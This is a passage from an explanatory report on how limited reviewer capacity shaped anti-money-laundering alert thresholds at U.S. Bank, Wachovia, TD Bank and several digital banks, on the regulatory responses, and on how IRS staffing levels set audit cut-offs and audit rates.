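The high yield near the threshold gave managers a reason to review more alerts. The lower yield in the look-back, about 11 alerts for each additional report, indicates how much work a full correction would have taken. Most parts of the look-back covered about six months, so the extra alerts came to roughly 4,000 a month. That would have added about 125 alerts a month to the existing work of each of the 32 investigators.

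The bank also limited its work on the money transfers in the table. From 2009 it let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, although it knew its monitoring system would not cover these transactions. In 2012 the branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions, about half of them for non-customers. In 2013 the bank filed about seven reports a month on Western Union activity and did not increase its reviews because it lacked staff. It stopped serving non-customers in July 2014.

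### Penalties and new staff

The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the monitoring system to the size of the staff. The officials gave the regulator some documents with monthly alert numbers but did not disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when asked how they managed alerts. In 2013 the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The practice became known in 2014, after a new OCC examiner who had worked at the bank found evidence of the caps.

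Under the 2018 agreement, U.S. Bancorp had to pay $528 million. This consisted of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million penalty from the OCC, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The bank paid another $70 million to FinCEN, and a $15 million penalty from the Federal Reserve brought the total to $613 million. Besides the alert caps, the total covers thousands of inaccurate reports on cash transactions and the failure to report Tucker.

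FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to take sufficient action on the monitoring system's problems. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff.

By the time of the 2018 agreement, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements. Its staff for anti-money-laundering and related compliance had grown by 156% to 540, which implies an earlier staff of about 210. The 540 included 228 people whose duties involved investigating alerts. That may be a broader category than the 32 investigators of 2012, but the increase is large under any plausible definition. The bank had been able to afford more reviewers, and it hired them after regulators intervened.

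### Wachovia's earlier cap

FinCEN had penalized Wachovia for a similar practice eight years earlier (*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty*, 2010). Wachovia provided accounts that foreign banks and currency exchange businesses used to move money through the United States, and it handled more than six million wire transfers a month for the foreign banks. The unit that monitored these relationships had as few as three people when it started in 2005.

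Wachovia routinely adjusted its monitoring system to keep alerts on these customers at about 300 a month. Each alert covered a foreign bank's activity rather than a single payment, and contained 1,400 transactions on average and as many as 30,000. At that average, 300 alerts contained about 420,000 transactions. A supplementary system for wire transfers sometimes produced as few as 80 alerts a month. After the bank removed the caps in April 2009, the number of wire alerts at times exceeded 500.

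The increase is good evidence that the caps had been holding alerts down, but it does not show how many of the additional alerts were worth investigating. FinCEN found little record of Wachovia checking whether its monthly number of alerts suited the risk. Wachovia settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the evidence is less firm than at U.S. Bank.

Wachovia also saved time on individual cases. In 2008, one of its units cleared a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions without referring them for further review. The unit closed the alerts after the bank had filed a currency transaction report, a routine form for cash transactions above $10,000. In a later sample of 100 of these alerts, 85 showed signs of suspicious activity and should have been referred.

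Wachovia also reviewed the activity of 13 Mexican currency exchange businesses from 2004 to 2007. It filed more than 4,200 suspicious activity reports, many of them late, on over $8 billion in transactions. FinCEN attributed the bank's failures to poor customer records, weak controls, poorly trained staff and understaffing, so the alert caps cannot account for all of these reports. Wachovia forfeited $110 million and paid the OCC another $50 million.

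### New York's proposed ban

Federal agencies acted against both banks under the general duty to run an adequate anti-money-laundering program. In 2015 the New York Department of Financial Services proposed a specific ban on capping alerts to match staffing. Its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, known as Part 504, applies to state-chartered banks and New York branches of foreign banks, among others. It does not cover U.S. Bank, which has a national charter.

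The proposal would have barred a bank from changing its monitoring program to avoid filing suspicious activity reports or because it lacked the resources to review the alerts. A compliance officer who signed a false annual certification could also have faced criminal penalties.

The 2016 final rule dropped both provisions. Instead of the ban, it requires a bank that identifies a need for material improvement to document the problem and its plans to fix it. The regulator can inspect these documents.

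The final rule, in the text published by Justia and current to March 2024, still requires banks to fund a program that meets its standards and to have qualified people to review alerts. Banks must also set thresholds designed to detect suspicious activity and keep analyzing whether those thresholds remain relevant. A threshold set to match a small staff could break these requirements, but the regulator would have to show that the program was inadequate. Under the proposed ban, the regulator would only have had to show that the bank made the change for lack of staff.

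Banks can reasonably object that a ban of this kind, which depends on the bank's motive, could discourage useful changes to monitoring rules. They adjust these rules regularly, and good adjustments often reduce the number of alerts. If a rule flags 1,000 customers and leads to two reports, dropping it frees investigators for cases that are more likely to matter. A bank might drop the rule because its investigators are overloaded and still find more crime as a result.

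The objection holds only if few of the discarded alerts would have led to reports, which a below-threshold test can check. Such a test would support dropping a rule that produces two reports per 1,000 alerts. U.S. Bank's tests showed that the caps were removing useful alerts.

### Federal rules in 2026

Under a federal law that took effect in January 2021, banks should direct more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities than lower-risk ones. FinCEN proposed rules to implement this in 2024. Industry commenters objected that the wording gave banks too little freedom to move resources, and that examiners might still penalize them for doing so. In April 2026 FinCEN withdrew that version and published a new proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

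The new proposal uses the law's wording and largely accepts the industry's argument. FinCEN wants banks to spend less time on lower-priority work that could distract from serious threats, and does not want examiners to second-guess reasonable decisions about resources. Once a bank has a properly designed program, regulators could take significant action over how the bank runs it only if the failures were significant or systemic. They would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice.

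The law firm Orrick, in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), points out that existing guidance calls for risk-based programs, so the proposal may reduce banks' work less than it suggests. The rules were still proposals in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In July, the Federal Reserve had published a matching proposal for the banks it supervises.

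The proposal would not let banks set thresholds by staffing alone. Examiners would check whether a bank based its use of resources on a reasonable assessment of its risks, and whether it knew or should have known that a lack of resources was undermining its program. FinCEN's examples of serious failure include failing to carry out procedures on time because resources have become inadequate, and using monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions.

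U.S. Bank's conduct would probably still count as a serious failure under this standard. The bank kept its alert limits for years, even though its own tests showed that they caused it to miss suspicious activity and its staff repeatedly asked for more investigators. A bank that had assessed its risks carefully and reduced only low-yield alerts would have a much stronger defence.

FinCEN also mentions backlogs as a sign that a program may be failing. A cap keeps the queue short, so examiners would also need evidence from below the alert threshold, such as the tests that U.S. Bank stopped in 2012.

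## TD Bank and the fast-growing digital banks: more customers than reviewers could check

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, kept its alerts down by leaving most of its customers' transactions out of its monitoring system, rather than by capping alerts as U.S. Bank did. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), which sets out criminal charges against the bank's parent, the system missed 92% of all transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. The missed transactions numbered about 14.6 billion and were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the value of all transactions.

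### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank belongs to a Canadian group and has more than 10 million US customers. The group expected every department, including anti-money-laundering, to keep its budget flat from year to year even as revenue grew, a policy managers called the "flat cost paradigm". The group spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%. In a 2019 email, the head of the anti-money-laundering department wrote of the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance. The US budget still stayed roughly flat, and in self-assessments he and the senior US officer took credit for keeping within it.

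The monitoring system checked transactions against about 40 rules, which the bank called scenarios. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no scenarios, removed at least nine, and made no substantive changes to the thresholds in the existing ones. From about 2011, the system did not monitor domestic electronic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), transfers between TD Bank accounts, or most checks.

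The prosecutors' figures imply that the transactions TD Bank monitored averaged about $5,000, while those it didn't monitor averaged about $1,250. A bank could defend checking larger payments first if it had compared the risks, but TD Bank never systematically reviewed what it monitored after 2008. In 2012 its risk assessment raised ACH payments to medium risk, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed monitoring scenarios for these payments that year and again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

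The bank did not always monitor a product effectively, even after adding it to the system. Customers could use Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, from April 2017, but the bank didn't screen Zelle payments until March 2020. In August 2020 it added them to two scenarios written for wire transfers, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. Customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so their Zelle payments would almost never trigger an alert.

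### How a narrower scope lowers the deferral rate

The company in the earlier example should send 3,000 of its 100,000 daily cases to reviewers, who can finish only 1,200. Suppose it stops scoring the products that bring in 60% of its cases, and that these products carry the same mix of risks as the rest. The system now scores 40,000 cases and sends 1,200 to review. The deferral rate falls from 3% of all cases to 1.2%, while the threshold stays at 2.5%.

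Narrowing the scope costs more than raising the threshold. With a threshold of 6%, reviewers still see the 1,200 riskiest cases, and the 1,800 they skip have an average chance of error of 4%. Errors in those skipped cases cost 1,800 × 4% × $200 = $14,400 a day. With a narrower scope, the company also skips 1,800 cases, but they include some of the riskiest. If the top 1,200 have an average chance of error of 15%, the average for all 3,000 is 8.4%, and errors in the skipped cases cost 1,800 × 8.4% × $200 = $30,240 a day.

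Dropping products from monitoring is also harder to detect. A manager who divides the number of alerts by the number of scored cases gets 3% both before and after the change. A below-threshold test doesn't help, because it samples only scored cases, and transactions in the dropped products are never scored. To detect the change, an auditor has to compare the transactions that enter the monitoring system with a complete list of the bank's transactions.

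After U.S. Bank's settlement in February 2018, a senior TD Bank executive told an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, looked below the threshold of every scenario. By then TD had effectively stopped running below-threshold tests, partly for lack of resources, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one scenario.

### How much of this was a shortage of reviewers?

The evidence is strong for the few changes TD Bank did make. Nearly all of them reduced the number of alerts, and prosecutors say this was intentional and lowered the cost of review. For transactions with high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would not increase false positives. A bank adjusting its thresholds to risk would expect to raise some and lower others.

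Managers also gave lack of capacity as a reason for rejecting new monitoring. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers. Executives suspended that work in October 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of cost. The bank told the OCC in three successive years that new monitoring scenarios were in development, but never introduced them. In 2019 managers postponed a project on manual monitoring because there was "no capacity to do this".

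The reason TD Bank left whole types of transaction unmonitored is less clear. The bank began limiting what it monitored as early as 2008, several years before the period for which prosecutors describe flat budgets, and prosecutors don't explain the original decision. A consultant found in 2021 that old software also made new monitoring scenarios difficult to add. The budget limited spending on programmers as well as reviewers, so the evidence for a general shortage of money for monitoring is stronger than the evidence for a shortage of reviewers alone.

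Three money-laundering networks moved about $671 million through TD Bank. One of them, led by Da Ying Sze, moved $474 million. Sze had tried many banks and said TD Bank had by far the most permissive policies. In 2011 the bank switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, planning to adjust them and switch them back on. They stayed off until late 2022, and two of the networks made hundreds of millions of dollars of transactions without triggering alerts. But more alerts might not have stopped Sze, who deposited large sums in person and gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

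According to FinCEN, TD Bank admitted that it had willfully failed to run an adequate anti-money-laundering program. FinCEN also found that the bank had let significant backlogs persist and had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The agency fined the bank $1.3 billion and imposed a monitor for four years. Penalties from all US authorities totaled about $3.1 billion.

### Backlogs at digital firms

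Regulators penalized Starling, Monzo, N26, Coinbase and Block between 2021 and 2025 over their controls against financial crime. Starling and Monzo are app-based British banks, and N26 is a similar bank in Germany. Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency exchange in the United States. Block owns Cash App, a US payment service with more than 50 million users, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*.

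The figures below for the British banks come from the country's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling and its *Final Notice* (2025) on Monzo. N26's customer numbers come from Banking Dive. The backlog figures come from White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, except for Block's, which come from BankersOnline.

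| Firm | Growth | Review capacity | Work waiting or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | Profits up about 26% from 2018 to 2021 | Spending lower in 2021 than in 2018 | Substantial backlogs of alerts |
| Starling | 43,000 customers in 2017, 3.6 million in 2023 | Financial crime team under-resourced in 2022 | Backlog of high-risk customer reviews and screening alerts |
| Monzo | 590,000 customers in 2018, 5.8 million in 2022 | Significant increase in staff from August 2020 | Backlog, at times, of checks on customers with political links |
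| N26 | 3.7 million revenue-relevant customers in 2021, 4.8 million in 2025 | Over €80 million spent on staff and systems from 2022 | Almost 50 late reports from 2019 and 2020 |
| Coinbase | Rapid growth before late 2021 | Too few staff, then more than 1,000 contractors | More than 100,000 alerts in late 2021 |
| Block | Rapid growth in 2019 and 2020 | Company misjudged how many staff it needed | 18,000 alerts in 2018, more than 169,000 by 2020 |

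These figures don't include the number of permanent reviewers, so they are not enough to calculate any firm's load. But Block's backlog grew by about 151,000 in roughly two years, so arrivals exceeded completed reviews by about 6,000 a month.

New York's Department of Financial Services attributed this partly to Block's inability to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate. Block's new monitoring tools also produced more alerts, which shows that better detection can make a shortage of reviewers worse. Block filed some suspicious activity reports more than a year after the original alert, according to Willkie (2025).

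### Clearing a backlog with contractors

Coinbase hired its contractors to "burn through" the backlog, according to BakerHostetler's *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures*. Three of them together cleared about 73,000 alerts, but an outside audit firm found that more than half of this work failed a quality check. In samples of their work, one contractor failed on 96% of alerts, and another failed on 73% of alerts of one kind.

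If half of the 73,000 alerts needed another review, 36,500 would return to the queue, and Coinbase would pay to review each one twice. A correct decision with a poor explanation might fail a check, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer missed a crime. But according to Willkie (2023), Coinbase had to review thousands of alerts again because of weak supervision, inadequate training and poor quality control. At least 14,000 customers were also waiting for more thorough background checks at the end of 2021.

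Coinbase did not tell the regulator about the contractors' errors until July 2022, although it had agreed in February to report such problems as they arose (Schulte Roth & Zabel, 2023). It paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance over two years, according to Payments Dive. Block paid $80 million to 48 state regulators and a separate fine to New York.

### When alerts are missing or reviews are poor

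Monzo's reviewers often finished reviewing an alert without reaching a conclusion. In the first half of 2019, the bank recorded 45% of its monitoring alerts as "undecided", meaning that a reviewer had noticed something unusual but could not explain a clear suspicion. Some went to another reviewer, but staff could also close them. In 2020, the FCA required Monzo to appoint an outside expert, who examined 30 cases that reviewers had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the reviews had little value.

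The FCA mostly describes poor preparation at Monzo, though lack of time may also have contributed. In late 2019 the bank had no written guide to investigating alerts, and some staff lacked experience or training. Its system also didn't record which transaction had triggered an alert, so reviewers had to work this out themselves.

Because its searches produced so many false matches, Monzo at times also ignored negative news reports about a personal customer unless it had another reason for concern. This reduced the number of reviews, but Monzo knew it might miss serious reports.

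Starling narrowed its monitoring by mistake. From July 2017 to January 2023, a faulty setting caused its system to compare customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK's financial sanctions list. For the last seven months of that period, the system produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers. The bank could have found the fault much sooner if it had tracked the number of alerts.

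After Starling corrected the setting, it rechecked all 3.5 million customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. A separate review of nearly four million past payments produced another 795,712, about one for every five payments. The faulty setting had hidden a large amount of work from reviewers, although a shortage of reviewers had not caused the fault.

### Limiting growth instead of adding reviewers

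A regulator can also ease the load on reviewers by limiting how fast a bank adds customers while it hires and trains more reviewers. In October 2021 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month. According to BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), the limit would let the bank devote more resources to identifying customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones.

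The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) limits TD Bank's total US assets to their level at the end of September 2024. The limit lasts until the bank has complied with the order and the OCC ends it, though the OCC can suspend it temporarily. If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can make it reduce its assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% in each later year. The order also requires the board to certify, before paying dividends, that the bank has assigned enough staff and money to fixing its failures.

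The FCA used a narrower restriction. Starting in August 2020, it barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers, and it did the same to Starling in September 2021. Both banks had formally applied for the restriction at the FCA's request.

A limit on new customers does little about a bank's existing customers, who keep making transactions. N26 had about seven million customers in 2021, according to FF News' *N26 fined 4.25 million euros for money laundering*. With a limit of 50,000 new customers a month, it could still add 600,000 in a year, or 8.6%. Suppose a bank of this size starts with a load of 1.5, no customers leave, and alerts grow in line with customer numbers. After a year, its load is 1.63, and it needs 63% more reviewer capacity to bring the load down to 1. If customer numbers had grown by 50% instead, it would have needed 125% more. The limit makes hiring easier to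 plan, but the backlog keeps growing until the bank has hired enough reviewers.

N26 fits this pattern. BaFin fined it €4.25 million in 2021 for late suspicious transaction reports, and later €9.2 million for reporting failures in 2022, when the limit on new customers was already in force. N26 (2024) responded that it had spent more than €80 million on staff and systems since 2022. The limit had risen to 60,000 new customers a month by the time BaFin lifted it in June 2024, according to RTÉ's *German online bank N26 says new customer limit lifted*. Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024) reports that the limit had stalled the bank's growth.

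In December 2025 BaFin imposed new restrictions on N26 and appointed another monitor. Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reports that the deficiencies BaFin named included risk and complaint management, so they do not show that the earlier work against money laundering had failed. By November 2026 N26 had about six million revenue-relevant customers and planned to at least double that number by 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026).

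### Why Starling and Monzo broke their limits

A ban on high-risk customers is harder for a regulator to enforce than a limit on new customers or total assets, because the bank must first identify which customers are high-risk. Starling and Monzo were under restrictions partly because they did this badly. Starling opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers whom it should have refused. Monzo opened 33,039 accounts in breach of its restriction, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. Monzo estimated that other failures in its controls may have let in 34,262 more high-risk customers.

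Starling had not told the engineers responsible for changing its systems that the restriction existed. Consultants also found that its financial crime team lacked the resources and expertise to do its job properly. Breaches fell sharply after Starling introduced automated daily checks, which were fully in place by the end of May 2023. Its first month without a breach was April 2024, more than two and a half years after the restriction began.

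At Monzo, technical flaws and human error let high-risk applicants through. For example, the bank failed to apply the new checks to applications already in progress. Monzo kept growing under the restriction because most applicants were not high-risk. Its customer base more than doubled between February 2022 and April 2025, to over 12 million. By the time the FCA lifted the restriction in February 2025, Monzo had carried out all of the outside expert's recommendations. The restriction, the outside review and heavy hiring overlapped, so nobody can say how much the restriction contributed to the improvement.

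The FCA calculated that Starling had earned £900,000 from the customers it should have refused, or about £18 each. It fined the bank £29 million for accepting them and for the failures in sanctions screening. It fined Monzo £21 million. The FCA added £10 million for the repeated breaches when calculating Monzo's fine, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025).

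### The firms' explanations

Several of the firms say they have since fixed the problems. Monzo's chief executive, TS Anil, said the findings concerned a period that had ended three years earlier, and the bank pointed to its investment in financial crime experts (Fortune, 2025). Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and said it had discovered and reported the breaches itself, but according to the FCA, the bank took about five weeks to report the first one. Block admitted none of New York's findings and said the settlement mainly concerned Cash App's past compliance program (Claims Journal, 2025).

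Hiring more reviewers was arguably only part of the answer. A consultant told TD Bank in 2019 that outdated settings were producing a large volume of alerts and leaving less time for high-risk customers. Monzo's outside reviewers found many false positives that year and no attempt to recalibrate the system. Better rules would have reduced the load at both banks without any new reviewers. Coinbase's contractors show that a firm may gain little from hiring a thousand people it cannot train or supervise.

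But better rules also take staff and money, because someone has to test each rule, examine the cases it misses and write a replacement. TD Bank cut back on this work to save money, so its reviewers kept reviewing alerts from outdated rules.

### What penalized firms can show

Regulators publish far more detail about firms they penalize than about firms that keep up with their reviews. A bank that grew as quickly as Starling but hired enough reviewers in time would probably not appear in any enforcement notice. These cases show how a firm can fall behind, but not how often firms do.

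A 2021 FCA review is somewhat more representative because it selected banks by type, not for proven failures. It covered six app-based retail banks, including Starling and Monzo, with more than eight million customers in total. The FCA concluded that such banks needed to expand their financial crime staff, processes and technology in line with their business. It also found that reviewers sometimes gave inadequate or inconsistent reasons for dismissing alerts.

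Still, the FCA chose this group because it was concerned that quick account opening might attract criminals. To measure how much rapid growth raises the risk of a backlog, a regulator would need customer numbers, alert counts and reviewer hours from all the banks it supervises, including slower-growing ones and those it has never penalized.

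## Tax audits in the United States: audit numbers and the size of the audit staff

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, publishes its instructions for choosing which tax returns to audit, along with most of the figures on how many returns it scores and how many people it employs to review them. Banks seldom publish such figures. In an audit, an IRS employee checks whether a return is correct. The agency accepts most other returns as filed, though it runs automated checks on them, such as comparing a return with what employers and banks have reported. An audit is therefore a form of deferral, with the audit rate as the deferral rate.

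### How the IRS chooses returns

IRS computers give most income tax returns a score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. The computer assigns weights to certain characteristics of a return and adds them up (IRS, 2015). A higher score means that a significant change in the tax owed is more likely. The IRS keeps the formulas secret and develops them from its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns. It ranks each return only against others of the same class, such as returns from individuals in one income band.

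Experienced auditors known as classifiers then read the highest-scoring returns, starting from the top. They decide whether to audit each one, which issues to look at (normally no more than three) and what grade of auditor the case needs. Under the IRS's *4.1.5 Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), they accept a return as filed if the likely adjustment is too small to justify the work. A different employee carries out the audit. An automated tool should replace the classifier where appropriate, and the auditor may then be the first person to look at the return.

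The score is one of many ways the IRS chooses returns to audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its report *IRS Return Selection* (2015) counts more than 30 methods in the IRS division for small businesses and self-employed people. But that division still used the score to choose most of its audits in 2020, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. TIGTA found that projects aimed at particular kinds of noncompliance were more productive than audits chosen by score. In 2019 TIGTA had also found that, in most classes of returns, the highest-scoring returns often did not lead to the largest assessments. The score predicts the chance of a significant change and not its size, so a high score does not necessarily mean a large assessment.

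### How the number of auditors sets the cut-off

Each year the small-business division plans how many audits its staff should start and finish. It bases the plan on long-term coverage goals for different kinds of taxpayer and on the resources in the budget request to Congress. The IRS's *4.1.1 Planning, Monitoring, and Coordination* (2020) defines the minimum cut-off as the lowest score "necessary to secure the number of returns required for audit". This threshold is capacity-bound, although the coverage goals also affect how many audits of each kind the agency plans.

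The IRS's *4.1.2 Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023) works through an example for one class of individual returns:

| Returns in the class | Number of returns | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% | 164 | 807 |
| Top 0.05% | 817 | 759 |
| Top 0.10% | 1,644 | 735 |
| Top 0.15% | 2,447 | 720 |

The division needs 1,000 returns, but the top 0.05% contains only 817, so the cut-off drops to 735. The same table would give a cut-off of 759 if the division needed 500 returns and 720 if it needed 2,000. The calculation doesn't use the cost of an audit or the tax the IRS loses by skipping one.

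To decide how many returns to order, local offices multiply their number of auditors by the months they are planning for and by the average number of audits each auditor starts in a month, then subtract the returns they already have. Suppose an office has 20 auditors who each start three audits a month. It needs 240 returns for four months, so if it already has 90, it orders 150. If five auditors leave, it needs 180 and orders 90. The 25% drop in staff reduces the order by 40% because the returns the office already has now cover a larger share of the work.

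The IRS also keeps its queue short. An office should generally hold no more than two or three months' supply of selected but unassigned returns, and staff can close surplus returns without an audit once the returns are too old. The IRS can therefore be short of auditors without building up a growing backlog like the ones that shortages caused at Block and Coinbase.

Staffing helps determine how many returns reach a classifier, but the IRS's 2026 rules for classifiers keep it out of the decision on a particular return. The rules state that the availability of auditors "should not impact the selection of a return". This instruction concerns location. If no suitable auditor works near the taxpayer, the IRS should do the audit remotely. Classifiers also may not give "resource issues" as their reason for accepting a return.

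The score predicts less well at lower levels, which is a better argument against the view that staffing alone sets the cut-off. The IRS tells staff to consider this when they set the cut-off, and it would be a sound reason not to select returns too far down the list. In the worked example, however, the number of returns needed determines the cut-off, which falls within the top 0.1% of the class.

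### Audit rates since 2010

The Congressional Budget Office (2020), in *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement*, found that IRS funding fell by 20% after inflation between 2010 and 2018, and staff by 22%. Funding and staff for enforcement fell by about 30%.

The share of individual returns that the IRS audited fell from 0.9% for tax year 2010 to 0.25% for tax year 2019, according to GAO's *Tax Compliance* (2022). IRS officials attributed the decline mainly to reduced staffing.

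Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. If audits had fallen only in proportion to enforcement staff, the rate would have been about 0.63%. Longer audits may explain part of the difference, since GAO found that average hours per audit more than doubled for people with incomes of $200,000 or more. The IRS also still had time to open audits of the most recent returns when GAO did its work, so the final rate for 2019 would be somewhat higher.

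The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS estimated it at $458 billion a year for 2008 to 2010, and projects $696 billion for 2022. The total tax owed also grew, and the estimated share that people pay on time stayed between about 82% and 85%, so these figures do not show that fewer audits led to more evasion. The estimates also rely on completed audits, so they are slow to reflect any change in behaviour.

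About $539 billion of the 2022 tax gap comes from people who report too little tax on their returns. Computer matching can find wages and interest that someone left out, because an employer or bank has reported them. It is much less useful for cash sales or inflated business expenses, where an auditor usually has to look at the records.

### The rise and fall in staff from 2023 to 2026

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS $79.4 billion in extra long-term funding. Congress later cut this to about $26 billion, taking $41.8 billion from enforcement, according to TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026). The agency hired quickly in 2024 but lost staff faster in 2025, when the new administration set out to shrink the federal workforce.

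TIGTA published the results in August 2026 in *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2025*. The figures below come from Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Fiscal years end on September 30. The staff numbers include both auditors and people who collect unpaid tax.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
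| Audits started, income above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits started, income up to $400,000 | More than 329,000 | 329,000 | 264,000 |
| Extra tax proposed after audits | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting unpaid tax | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |

By January 10, 2026, the staff had fallen to 17,517, which was 36% below the 2024 peak and 13% below the 2023 level. The year-end figure for 2025 may overstate how many people were working. In another IRS division, TIGTA found that the year-end count included employees who had accepted an offer to leave but were still on the payroll.

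About a third of the IRS's revenue agents, who handle the more complex audits, left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). In February 2026 the IRS also moved 1,173 employees involuntarily to taxpayer services, mostly to answer questions from the public. More than half came from senior grades.

The clearest evidence that capacity determined the number of audits comes from the small-business division. Its officials told TIGTA that they paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because they did not know what resources they would have. During the pause, a high score was not enough to get a return audited there, though the returns themselves had not changed.

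Individual audit starts fell by 30% in fiscal 2025, and TIGTA said staff cuts contributed to the decline, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The counts in the table show a smaller fall of 21%, from 387,000 to 307,000. The total behind the 30% figure may include audits that the table's income groups leave out. The IRS's Taxpayer Advocate Service reported more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, which fits the 30% figure better.

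Revenue from audits fell by 35%. This drop is harder to link to the decline in new audits, because an audit can take years to bring in money. Staff who left could no longer close cases that were already open, but the timing of a few large payments can also change the figure. Revenue had also been unusually high the year before, and compared with fiscal 2023, revenue in 2025 was down 8%. TIGTA expects more of the effect of the staff cuts to appear in later years.

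Headcount does not fully explain the audit numbers for 2024. Staff grew by 35% that year, yet the IRS started fewer audits of people with incomes up to $400,000, partly because the Treasury had promised not to raise their audit rate above historical levels. Audits of partnerships fell from 6,709 in 2023 to 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025. TIGTA attributed this to a reorganization, staff moves and training delays, as well as the later cuts. New auditors add little capacity until they are trained, and training them takes up experienced auditors' time.

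### What one more audit brings in

If the IRS set its cut-off by weighing costs against benefits, audits just below it would raise too little to be worth doing. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) used the agency's internal records of what each audit cost and raised to test what happens near the cut-off.

For tax returns from 2010 to 2014, the average audit brought in $2.17 for each dollar the IRS spent on it. Audits of richer taxpayers cost more but also brought in more per dollar spent, at $3.20 for those between the 99th percentile of income and the top 0.1%, and $6.30 for the top 0.1%.

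These are average returns, but a manager deciding whether to hire needs to know the return on one more audit. The researchers estimated this from the roughly 40% drop in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014, by comparing the revenue lost with the costs saved. Their method resembles the below-threshold tests at U.S. Bank, except that it measures money and covers cases the agency had stopped reviewing.

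These marginal audits, the ones the agency dropped, raised more revenue per dollar spent than the average audit, even though an agency that ranks tax returns well should drop its least productive audits first. They raised about as much as the other audits, and dropping them saved less than their average cost.

An invented example shows how an office's weakest audits can return more per dollar than its average. The office spends $10 million on 1,000 audits, including $4 million on managers, buildings and computers. The audits bring in $22 million, or $2.20 per dollar spent. The office drops its 100 weakest audits, which would have brought in $20,000 each. It loses $2 million in revenue but saves only $600,000, because it still pays for the managers, buildings and computers. The dropped audits would therefore have returned $3.33 for each dollar saved by cutting them, compared with the average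 of $2.20.

Boning and colleagues studied audits of randomly selected people and found that being audited also led people to report more tax in the following years. This extra tax was at least three times the amount raised by the original audit. With the later payments included, an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top 10% by income returned more than $12, compared with about $5 for people below the median.

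Under a risk-based threshold, the IRS would not necessarily keep adding audits until the last dollar spent brought in only one dollar. An audit moves money from a taxpayer to the government, but it also uses up the auditor's and the taxpayer's time. If Congress required $3 of revenue for each dollar of audit cost to allow for the burden on taxpayers, audits at both income levels would still qualify, and those in the top 10% would do so by a wide margin. This is strong evidence that the IRS was skipping audits worth doing, particularly of people with high incomes.

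The exact revenue per dollar spent on audits is less certain today, because the estimates come from tax returns filed more than a decade ago and newly hired auditors may be less productive than the experienced ones in the data. A large expansion would probably also raise less per added dollar. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 that an extra $20 billion over ten years for audits and collection would raise $61 billion, while $40 billion would raise $103 billion. The first $20 billion would therefore raise about $3 per dollar, and the second about $2.

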